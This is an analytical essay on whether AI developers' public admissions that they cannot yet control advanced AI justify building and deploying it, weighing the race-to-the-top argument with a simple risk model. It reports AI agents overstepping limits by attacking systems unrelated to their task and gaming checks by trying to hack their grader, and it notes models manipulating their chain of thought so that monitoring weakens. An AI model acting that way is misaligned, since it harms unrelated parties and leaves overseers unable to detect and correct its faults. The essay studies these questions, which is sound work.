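# Can a Developer's Stated Uncertainty About Controlling AI Justify or Undermine Its Decision to Deploy?

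## What developers say about control, and why their decisions are disputed

By September 2026, senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that train the most capable AI systems, had said publicly that they did not know how to keep control of the systems they expected to build next. Both companies went on building them. Control here means people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system, even if it pursues aims its makers did not intend. A developer that admits it may lose control and carries on should explain how the admission fits the decision, but the explanations offered so far conflict. Some people think that whoever sees the danger most clearly should build the systems, while others think that seeing the danger is a reason to stop. Colleagues within the companies disagree about this even when they hold nearly the same beliefs about the risk.

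### The Coxon resignation and the replies

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people (Associated Press, in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). In another post, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

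Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research into giving AI systems the aims their makers intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was "correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing very capable systems, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

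Some retellings overstate how much Hubinger agreed with Coxon. He confirmed Coxon's report of what AI researchers believe but did not accept the charge of irresponsibility, since he also wrote that he thought Anthropic was trying its best. The 10% is his personal estimate and covers ten years, whereas Coxon spoke of the end of the decade. On PBS NewsHour, in a transcript carried by TPT, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar paraphrased the figure as something "we" think, which makes Hubinger's estimate sound like the company's.

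The chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. The quotation is second-hand, but it fits what Amodei had just published. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI's growing part in building AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and so "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He and Coxon disagree about the remedy. Coxon had written that the answer might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, while Amodei wants pacing, a deliberate slowdown without a halt. The documents support paddo's conclusion that the two agree only on the diagnosis.

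Coxon's account is credible mainly because Hubinger and Marks, who do safety work, backed his description of the danger. Coxon himself had seen rather little of the safety work he was judging. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of making a model, and not on alignment, and he had not been at Anthropic long. Fortune's headline credits him with three years there, but that figure covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he spent most of the time at OpenAI. Ramkumar told PBS that Coxon had moved only a few months earlier, drawn by Anthropic's reputation for safety. Other accounts of his stay range from six weeks to four months.

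Critics also complain that talk of extinction is a sales pitch that makes the product sound all-powerful, raises the company's valuation and invites regulation that suits the leading firms. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, which counts against a financial motive in his case. Hubinger, Marks and Amodei cannot say the same, but "we have no plan" is unlikely to help sell a product, and Anthropic also gives warnings to investors, where false statements carry legal penalties. Developers who mean their warnings still have to explain why they go on building, while any who don't are misleading the public about a catastrophe and cannot use that danger to justify their work.

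### Alignment, deployment and recursive self-improvement

Alignment and control are easy to confuse. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the system tries to accomplish its task, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to general principles, such as honesty, when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new. A fully aligned system would hardly ever need to be stopped. A well-controlled system might have bad aims and still do little harm, because somebody would notice and switch it off. Developers can survive a failure of either alignment or control if the other holds, but the fear is that both will fail together.

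Something like that happened on a small scale in the summer of 2026. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The agents had learned some of the intended limits but not others, since they did keep to one rule, as Pachocki notes, and did not try to trick people into giving them access. OpenAI's announcement of the incident and a similar announcement by Anthropic came about a week apart, and both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring.

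Pachocki attributes this difficulty to generalisation. Training rewards good conduct in the situations it covers, but more capable models meet situations they have never seen, and nobody has a satisfactory theory that predicts what they will do there. Developers therefore have to monitor their models. OpenAI has done this mostly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces on the way to an answer. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages, which puts pressure on the reasoning too. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Less reliable monitoring weakens control because people cannot correct faults they have not noticed.

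A company can deploy a model by releasing it to customers or by using it internally to write code and run experiments. In September, OpenAI gave figures on its internal use, which Fortune (2026) reported. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents handled much of that work. People still decided whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" systems, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

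Use of this kind leads to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system speeds up the building of the next. OpenAI openly aims for this. *Hello World*, the opening post of its alignment research blog, describes research on how to develop and deploy AI capable of recursive self-improvement while keeping such systems controllable and auditable. The worry is that if each generation arrives sooner and relies more on the last to design it, people will have less chance to understand a system and find its faults before it helps design its successor.

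Withholding a model from the public therefore does not guarantee caution. A developer might refuse to sell a model and still deploy it internally, where a loss of control would be hardest to reverse. Even when a developer promises to delay internal use, the delay can be short. In November, Anthropic's own rules committed it, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate almost beyond words.

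### Earlier admissions, and what followed them

Developers had made similar admissions before September 2026. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, gave it four years to work out how to make superintelligent AI safe, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said that year that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and doubted that anyone did. He thought it might be enough to solve the smaller problem of aligning the next model, and then repeat the process for each later one.

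Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team. Ten months before the team's four years would have ended in July 2027, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling (training with ever more computing power) at full speed "for much longer". He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". OpenAI still plans, as it did three years earlier, to build an automated AI researcher and work through the alignment problem with its help.

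Anthropic's position in November was more confident than Hubinger's reply in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to comparing AI to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology, and that the right choices can make it very small. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that safe AI is possible, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

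This does not strictly contradict Hubinger, since something can be possible even if nobody is on course to do it. But Amodei says Anthropic will stop if it comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely. A developer that doesn't know whether AI can be built safely, which is the situation Hubinger described, never meets that condition. Pachocki writes instead that confidence in safety has to constrain scaling, so doubt counts against going ahead. He promises to withhold scaling "as needed" without specifying how much doubt is enough or who decides, although he eventually wants outside auditors or governments to enforce common standards.

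Leaders of other developers have also warned of the danger, in more general terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as did Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Signing such a letter shows that the signer takes the danger seriously, but not whether his company can control what it builds. The statements by Hubinger and Pachocki are unusual because they address that question.

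### Today's model, a future model and the industry's course

These statements address different questions, and much of the argument over them goes wrong because people quote a statement about one question as if it settled another.

Some statements about control concern a model that already exists, so its developer can at least partly test them. For example, Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model when he published, was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, and that monitoring this class of model had become harder.

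Other statements concern future models. The plan that Hubinger says is missing is one for superintelligence. Amodei's most quoted warning, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, is about a swarm more capable than the one in the Hugging Face incident and similarly misaligned. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) repeats the timeframe but omits this condition, which makes the warning sound like a forecast about products already on sale. Axios was more careful, telling readers that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat and that the worry was about systems that would soon improve themselves.

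Hubinger's 10% was an estimate for the whole industry, of the chance that AI kills everyone, whoever builds it. If he is right, the risk is 10% with Anthropic in the field. Without Anthropic it might be 12%, in which case the company is lowering the risk, or 8%, in which case it is raising it. His estimate is compatible with both, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's involvement does good or harm.

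A developer therefore changes the subject when it answers a question about its next model by pointing to the good behaviour of its current one. A critic does the same by citing the 10% against the release of a model that nobody thinks capable of killing anyone. The decisions are still connected, because sales of the current model help pay for the next one, and the company uses the current model to help build it. Someone who objects to the future model can reasonably object to the present one on those grounds, but their objection then depends on those links, which they need to argue for.

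### A reason to build, or a reason to stop

Coxon summarised the case for building when he wrote that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) also reports his charge that Anthropic races because it thinks it is the only responsible lab. Amodei calls his own strategy a "Race to the Top", by which he means pulling other companies towards safer practice to lower the total risk. He denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. The strongest argument Pachocki sees for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them as a defence against other AI, though he warns against letting this become an excuse for recklessness. On all these views, admitting uncertainty about control helps the developer's case because it is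 evidence that the people in charge understand what they are handling.

The other side treats the admission as close to a confession. Senator Bernie Sanders, who said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, remarked that the people building the technology admit the threat. The writer Cal Newport seems to have taken Hubinger's reply as something worse, since he titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. "Threatened" is unfair to Hubinger, who was reporting a fear about AI in general. Häggström offers a better comparison, in which a driver in thick fog knows the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is, and proposes to slow down when he ought to stop.

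The image has only one car, but the case for building depends on there being several developers, each putting all of humanity at risk. A developer that stops is still exposed to the risk from the others. Häggström's advice is plainly right for a lone developer. When there are several, whether it is right depends on what the others do next and whether a careful developer can still influence them after stopping.

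Coxon also raised an objection that the point about extra cars does not address. He wrote that a step of this size "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", referring to the office chat program. His objection is about authority, and one could still hold that Anthropic's staff have no right to decide for everybody else even if somebody proved that the company lowers the total risk.

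Franzen, a technology journalist, thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people who misuse AI are the greater danger. If he is right, neither side can rely on the extinction estimate. But intelligence is not obviously the same as good will, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident were capable enough to break into systems they should not have accessed. And even if misuse is the greater danger, developers would still be releasing something whose use they cannot fully control.

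A developer's admission that it may not be able to control AI does not by itself settle whether it should continue. The best evidence is that Coxon and Hubinger roughly agree on the danger but made different choices. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, observes that Hubinger found the reasoning about competitors good enough to go on working under and Coxon did not. Their individual choices also affect the industry less than the company's would. When Coxon left, Anthropic lost one researcher and the race continued, whereas if Anthropic stopped, the industry would lose one of its leading competitors. A person could therefore consistently think that Coxon was right to leave and that Anthropic is right to continue. A developer that cites uncertainty about control as a reason to build AI needs further claims about what its rivals would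 do in its absence and how much safer its own work is than theirs. A critic who concludes from the same uncertainty that the developer should stop needs either the opposite claims or a principle, like Coxon's, that holds whatever the rivals do.

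## The argument for proceeding, premise by premise

Anthropic's shortest defence of developing AI appears in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document addressed to its own AI model. The company writes that it is developing a technology it believes may be among the most dangerous in human history, but it calls this "a calculated bet" rather than a contradiction. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to developers who care less about safety.

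It takes more than this to get from a fear of AI to a product on sale. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Others will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. The way developers build it changes how dangerous it is.
3. We would build it more carefully than whoever would take our place.
4. We can influence the outcome only from at or near the frontier.
5. We can stay there only by releasing and selling models.

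Therefore we should build powerful AI and deploy it.

Anthropic's documents together contain all five premises, while OpenAI's are clearest about the need to be at the frontier and to pay for it. The argument also needs an unwritten premise, that a developer may do whatever lowers the total risk. Coxon was denying this premise when he objected that a private company should not launch something of this size, and he could have made that objection while accepting the other five.

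### Others will build it anyway

Amodei makes the boldest version of the claim about others in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and computing power. If any one developer held back, he expects its rivals would get there "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, he thinks authoritarian countries would keep going, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop. He concludes that stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable".

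Eight months later Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. This is a smaller change than it looks, since in the January essay he already hoped for a "slight moderation", in which export controls on chips hold the autocracies back for a few years and the democracies use their lead to build more carefully. But in September he also wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. The word "nearly" in "nearly as fast" therefore matters. If powerful AI would arrive some months later without a given company, those months have some value by Amodei's own reckoning, and the company has to count losing them as a harm of taking part, even if somebody else would eventually build the same thing. The premise is also partly self-fulfilling, since each developer that acts on it gives the others more reason to believe it.

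The "others" are sometimes rival companies and sometimes states. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and in November that such states must not be allowed to get there first. This is a good reason for some democracy to have a capable developer, but a weak reason for that developer to be Anthropic, because OpenAI and Google would still exist without it and can each make the same argument. The fear of authoritarian states is also mainly about who will control AI, whereas the admission at issue is that perhaps nobody will, and building an AI system in the United States doesn't make it safer if it escapes its developer's control.

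Amodei concedes in the January essay that these two fears conflict, since building carefully takes time and staying ahead of the autocracies leaves less of it. By November he was relying less on the argument about China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a mostly critical commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of Amodei's reply that there are other ways to restrain China and that the existing lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Anyone who accepts that reply can hardly cite China as a reason to release a model this month rather than next.

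### Whether care helps, and whose

The premise that how AI is built changes the risk is a factual claim about the technology. Amodei says the risk of losing control depends on how carefully a developer trains a model, how well the developer can inspect the model's internals, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) allowed that this premise might be false. It describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and a catastrophic failure is unlikely whoever builds the systems. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", and people must not develop or deploy very advanced AI. A careful developer makes a large difference to the risk of catastrophe only in the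 intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, the most it can do is discover that the problem is essentially unsolvable and raise the alarm.

The 2023 post adds that signs of the pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot, so Anthropic should always act as if it may be in that scenario unless it has sufficient evidence that it is not. That wording required the company to have evidence that the problem could be solved, whereas Amodei's November 2026 promise to stop lets it continue until there is evidence that the problem can't be solved. The 2023 sentence was not a promise to halt, and Anthropic built several generations of models after writing it. Still, the burden of proof seems to have shifted in a direction that suits Anthropic's commercial interests.

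Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the power of careful work without arguing for it. Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view a theory of alignment by "operational excellence", and grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. The dispute is about systems more capable than their human supervisors, and success with today's models is only weak evidence about such systems.

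The premise that *we* would be more careful than our replacements is a different sort of claim, because the company making it is judging its own character and benefits from a favourable verdict. In *Anthropic*, a note on the 2023 post, Matuschak found no discussion of the incentives of the founders, the funders, the employees or the organisation itself. All of them would face enormous pressure to accelerate, he writes, and a claim that they will resist it "needs extended justification". He also found nothing on how Anthropic's conduct would affect other developers. Amodei partly answers this second complaint in his later essays. He addresses incentives less, beyond saying that Anthropic has sometimes given up money.

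OpenAI's history suggests that Matuschak is right to worry. In a letter to California's attorney general defending its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) recalls that it grew out of a conversation about developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for humanity as a whole and not for private profit, and its founders chose a non-profit structure for that reason. OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In the same letter, it stresses how much funding developing AGI requires and quotes its charter on the need to be at the cutting edge. The premise about selling can therefore undermine the premise about care, since OpenAI's claim to be a better builder rested partly on its non-profit form, which the expense of staying at the frontier put under strain.

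OpenAI's charter, which Euronews (2026) dates to 2018, treats the comparison with rivals more seriously than most later documents do. It promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A developer that cares only about who is most careful should be willing to make this promise, because the most careful builder might be another developer.

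### Working at the frontier and the race to the top

Developers say they must be at the frontier because they cannot do the necessary research anywhere else, and because nobody listens to a company that has fallen behind. OpenAI simply asserts in its charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" and that advocacy alone would be insufficient.

In its post, Anthropic supports the research claim by arguing that large models behave differently in kind from small ones, and that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. It also argues that some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written set of principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need convincing proof, which Anthropic expects to come only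 from large models. Anthropic adds in a footnote that buying access to somebody else's model is not enough, because researchers have to be able to examine its internals and retrain it.

This is a fairly strong case for giving safety researchers deep access to frontier models. It is less clear whether they must also own a company that trains such models. Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its work and wants governments to require the same of its rivals. This is not a full substitute for owning a developer, because evaluators mostly check other people's work and don't run large research programmes. But it shows that researchers could have more access than ordinary customers without building a competing model.

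The claim about influence rests on the race to the top. Amodei says many candidates choose Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice, and he asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that rivals can copy and risk analyses that help the public judge the whole industry. Amodei's examples at the Council on Foreign Relations included Anthropic's scaling policy, the first of its kind, which sets the safeguards a model must have according to its dangerous capabilities.

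The theory does not require rivals to be good, only to want the same recruits and customers. But this means the practices that spread should be the ones recruits and customers like, which may not be the ones that matter most for control. Publishing a policy document is cheap, but holding back a finished model for three months is expensive, and a rival might well prefer to lose a few candidates. Mowshowitz has a smaller worry that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, and so mislead other companies about what attracts staff. The main evidence for the hiring effect is also Amodei's own recollection, although he was well placed to notice it.

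Amodei himself raises the more serious difficulty. The race to the top works better for the leading company, he says, because it can pull the others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension and says Anthropic has navigated it imperfectly. Mowshowitz argues that by racing towards superintelligence to lead by example, Anthropic induces its rivals to race on capability as well as safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate.

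His objection depends on that last judgement. Someone who thought Anthropic's practices were nearly good enough could accept a somewhat faster race in exchange for spreading them. But the company's candour weakens its case here. If Hubinger is right that there is not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence, then nobody at Anthropic can say that its standards would be sufficient even if everyone adopted them, and the acceleration is harmful whether or not the standards are sufficient.

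It also matters how close to the lead a developer has to be. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a developer that is behind, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to be content with second place. Some people thought Anthropic planned to do that. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the complaint that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The company then released Claude 3 Opus and later systems that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change. This is a critic's account, and it describes an impression rather than a promise. But the impression had some basis, because the 2023 post said that Anthropic generally kept its capabilities research unpublished to avoid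 speeding up progress.

### From entering the field to releasing a model

The argument for selling models, and not just building them, rests on the developer's need for money. Askell and colleagues call commercial success central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. The high cost of frontier training shows that a developer must sell something, but not that it must sell this model now.

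The first version of Claude illustrates the gap. Anthropic trained it in the spring of 2022 and, according to the 2023 post, decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months. Anthropic was unsure of the model's safety properties and of whether it wanted to "kick off a race". By waiting, it arguably gave up a chance at the success ChatGPT had soon afterwards. Anthropic still reached the frontier, so in this case staying in the field did not require releasing the model as soon as it was ready.

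Its reason for eventually releasing Claude is also revealing. The 2023 post says that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had become smaller. This is a reason to think that the release would do little to speed up the race, and says nothing about whether Claude was safe. (The post does say, separately, that the systems of that time posed no imminent concern.)

A developer's admission of uncertainty about control therefore supports the case for its building AI, but not the case for releasing a particular model. If AI may escape control, and if careful work makes that less likely, then it matters a great deal who builds it, and a developer that sees the danger has some claim to be among the builders. But "We do not know how to control systems of this kind" cannot be evidence that one of them is under control, and if anything it is evidence against that. Evidence of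 control has to come from tests of the model and from the safeguards around it.

OpenAI's conduct in September shows why the two questions need separate answers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) noted that the company had released GPT-6 Astra, heralded as a "generational leap", only days before Pachocki published his warning about scaling. The warning concerned the models that would come after Astra, so it does not show that the release was wrong. Even good reasons for OpenAI to exist, though, would not have shown that Astra was ready.

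A developer stretches the argument when it defends a particular release with the case for its own existence. If somebody asks whether Anthropic should have released a model in March or waited until June, it doesn't help to say that less careful companies would otherwise take Anthropic's place, because Anthropic would still be there in June. The case for entering the field compares a world with the company to a world without it. The alternatives to a release are usually much less drastic, such as a short delay, a smaller group of users or stronger safeguards. The company can fairly reply that enough delays would push it off the frontier. It then has to show that delaying this particular model would do serious damage, and the answer will vary from release to release.

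OpenAI has since offered a case for releasing that does not mention rivals. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits the charter's sentence about the cutting edge and instead defends "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each level of capability. Altman expects AI's behaviour to become harder to predict and writes that "we embrace that uncertainty", by advancing carefully, deploying in stages and learning from what happens. He thus offers the uncertainty itself as a reason to release, because the company learns what its models do by releasing them. His example is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI was nervous about releasing, needlessly as it turned out.

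Learning from deployment works for mistakes that people can correct afterwards. GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage, so its harmless release is little evidence about a system that might resist correction. Altman does say that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company will err on the side of caution when it is uncertain. A company can consistently treat uncertainty both as a reason to release a system and learn from it, and as a reason for caution. But these reasons favor opposite choices when the company decides whether to release a particular system, and Altman's principles do not specify which takes priority.

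### Sincere warnings and hype

Many critics don't address the premises because they doubt that the people making the argument believe their own warning. They reason that people who thought their product might kill everyone would stop making it, so the warning must serve some other purpose. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) interprets talk of extinction as a claim that the insiders' work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) likewise treats it as an advertisement for the technology's power. Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, says AI leaders must have "ulterior reasons" and puts the chance of doomsday at 0%. Huang sells the chips that AI companies train on and would lose business in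 a slowdown, so if a financial interest is enough to discredit a speaker, it also discredits him.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in a 62-page recorded debate in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei worried about an arms race in which companies neglected safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of developers to prevent one. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

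Alexander also cites people with no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger full-time. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million of equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Alexander also mentions one of the dissenters, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

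This is enough to refute the theory that the companies invented the danger to raise their share prices, but it doesn't support their case for building. Hinton and Kokotajlo agree with Amodei about the danger, and both left the companies where they worked. Their agreement makes the warning credible. It isn't evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI would handle the danger better than somebody else.

Alexander's reply also barely addresses the best of the critical articles, Lennard's (2026) *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard asks whether the warnings are hype to draw in investment, and notes that the same people are likely to profit from both AI and spending on AI safety. She also acknowledges that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which counts against the theory that they are a sales pitch. But she thinks that guessing at billionaires'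 beliefs is a waste of time. Whatever they believe, she argues, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes, and it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Evidence about what Amodei thought in 2013 doesn't answer that argument. However, her complaint is about attention, so even if she is right, the danger may still be real and the argument for proceeding may still be sound.

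A developer can sincerely believe that its AI is dangerous and still deploy it, so the hype charge is wrong to assume that a believer would stop. A surgeon who thinks an operation has a one in ten chance of killing the patient may still operate if she also believes that the patient will have the operation regardless and that the only other surgeon available loses one patient in seven. Her decision is consistent with her beliefs, but it could still be wrong. She may have misjudged her colleague or overestimated her own skill, or perhaps the patient could have waited. Her patient can also refuse the operation, whereas most people have no such choice about AI.

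A person can consistently want a rule that slows everybody and decline to slow down alone, though some critics see a contradiction in developers who warn about AI and keep building it. In July more than 1,000 people, including Amodei, Pachocki and senior researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta, signed an open letter warning of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, observes that most such people beg the world to make them slow down, then go back to work building more powerful AI. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, finds the statements by Altman and Amodei full of contradictions for much the same reason. Thompson suspects delusion more than deceit, since he describes people convinced that they have no choice. If he is right, they are mistaken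 about whether others would build it anyway, and their sincerity does not correct that mistake.

Failing to stop is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, because a developer that believed the argument would also keep going. Refusing precautions that it could take without losing its place would be stronger evidence. On 18 September, Legum (2026) wrote in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that there was no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its development, and called Amodei's proposals relatively toothless. By November, Anthropic had outside evaluators working inside the company, and Amodei was claiming that it had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. That plausibly describes sincere people who also run a business, but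 their company could still be no safer than the one that would replace it.

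## Does taking part lower the total risk?

The case for proceeding is that the world is safer with a careful developer in the race than without one. A short calculation shows what must be true for that claim to hold. It uses a simplified model invented for this purpose, not taken from any developer's documents.

Suppose that one AI system will prove decisive, so that humanity avoids a catastrophe only if people keep control of that system. Five quantities then matter:

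- *r* is the risk of catastrophe if only the other developers build.
- *k* is the risk if the careful developer's system is the decisive one.
- *s* is the chance that it is.
- *a* is the risk that the careful developer adds by speeding its rivals up.
- *b* is the risk that it removes by spreading safer practice among them.

If the careful developer stays out, the total risk is *r*. If it takes part, the total is *sk* + (1 − *s*)(*r* + *a* − *b*). Taking part therefore lowers the total risk only if

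*s*(*r* − *k*) > (1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*).

The left side is the benefit of sometimes having a safer builder in the decisive position. The right side is the net harm the developer causes by influencing its rivals, which counts only when one of them is in that position.

If *r* is 20%, *k* is 15%, *s* is 0.25, *a* is 3 percentage points and *b* is 1 point, the total risk with the developer is 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 22, or 20.25%, slightly worse than the 20% without it. If *b* is 2 points instead, the total falls to 19.5%. The developer breaks even when *b* is one and a third points. To know whether it was helping, the developer would have to know its influence on its rivals to within a fraction of a percentage point, and nobody has measured that influence well.

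The left side depends on the gap between *r* and *k*, so a larger danger does not by itself strengthen the case for taking part. Suppose control is so hard that the risk is 80% with an ordinary developer and 79% with a careful one. The left side then shrinks from 1.25 points to 0.25, and taking part raises the total risk with either value of *b*. An admission that nobody knows how to control superintelligence is evidence that *r* is high, but it may also be evidence that care makes little difference, as in the pessimistic scenario of Anthropic's 2023 post.

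### Has safer practice spread?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the fullest case for a large *b*. It describes how a frontier developer might improve its rivals' conduct by trying out a safety practice under commercial pressure, working out how to make it cheap, and then publishing it. Other companies could then afford to copy the practice, and governments could see that it is realistic enough to require. Anthropic argues that people outside such a company could only theorise about what is practical.

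Its examples include Constitutional AI, the Petri tool for testing how models behave, and sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to pick out the concepts a model uses internally. The company says these are now widely used, and that Clio, its system for studying how people use AI without exposing their conversations, inspired similar work elsewhere. These are real contributions, but wide use among researchers does not necessarily lower the risk at OpenAI or Google, and some of the techniques also help make better products. Constitutional AI, for example, probably adds to both *a* and *b*, because it replaces some of the human feedback in training with feedback from an AI, which makes a well-behaved model cheaper to build.

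The best-known case of apparent imitation is the scaling policy. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order fits a race to the top, but *Two Anthropics*, a commentator's blog post, points out that shared regulatory pressure could also explain why rivals have similar frameworks. The British government applied such pressure when it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Anthropic may have sped up its rivals' policies by some months, or influenced their content, without being the reason they exist. If rivals do copy Anthropic's policies, they may also loosen theirs when Anthropic does.

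Some of Anthropic's practices have not spread. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei saying that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company. In this case, customers are pulling rivals away from the safer practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic still does. However, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) found in July that people at rival labs increasingly shared Anthropic's main worry, that AI is moving faster than anyone can safely control. They may have reached that view by watching their own models rather than through Anthropic's influence.

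*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a post, argues that *b* could be small because safety measures are optional without regulation. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Only cautious developers adopt the measures, and doing so slows them down. Investors then move to whoever is ahead, and AI that helps build better AI widens the gap, until a reckless company leads. In the model, better safety research would lower *k* but also lower *s*, because the careful developer would be less likely to build the decisive system.

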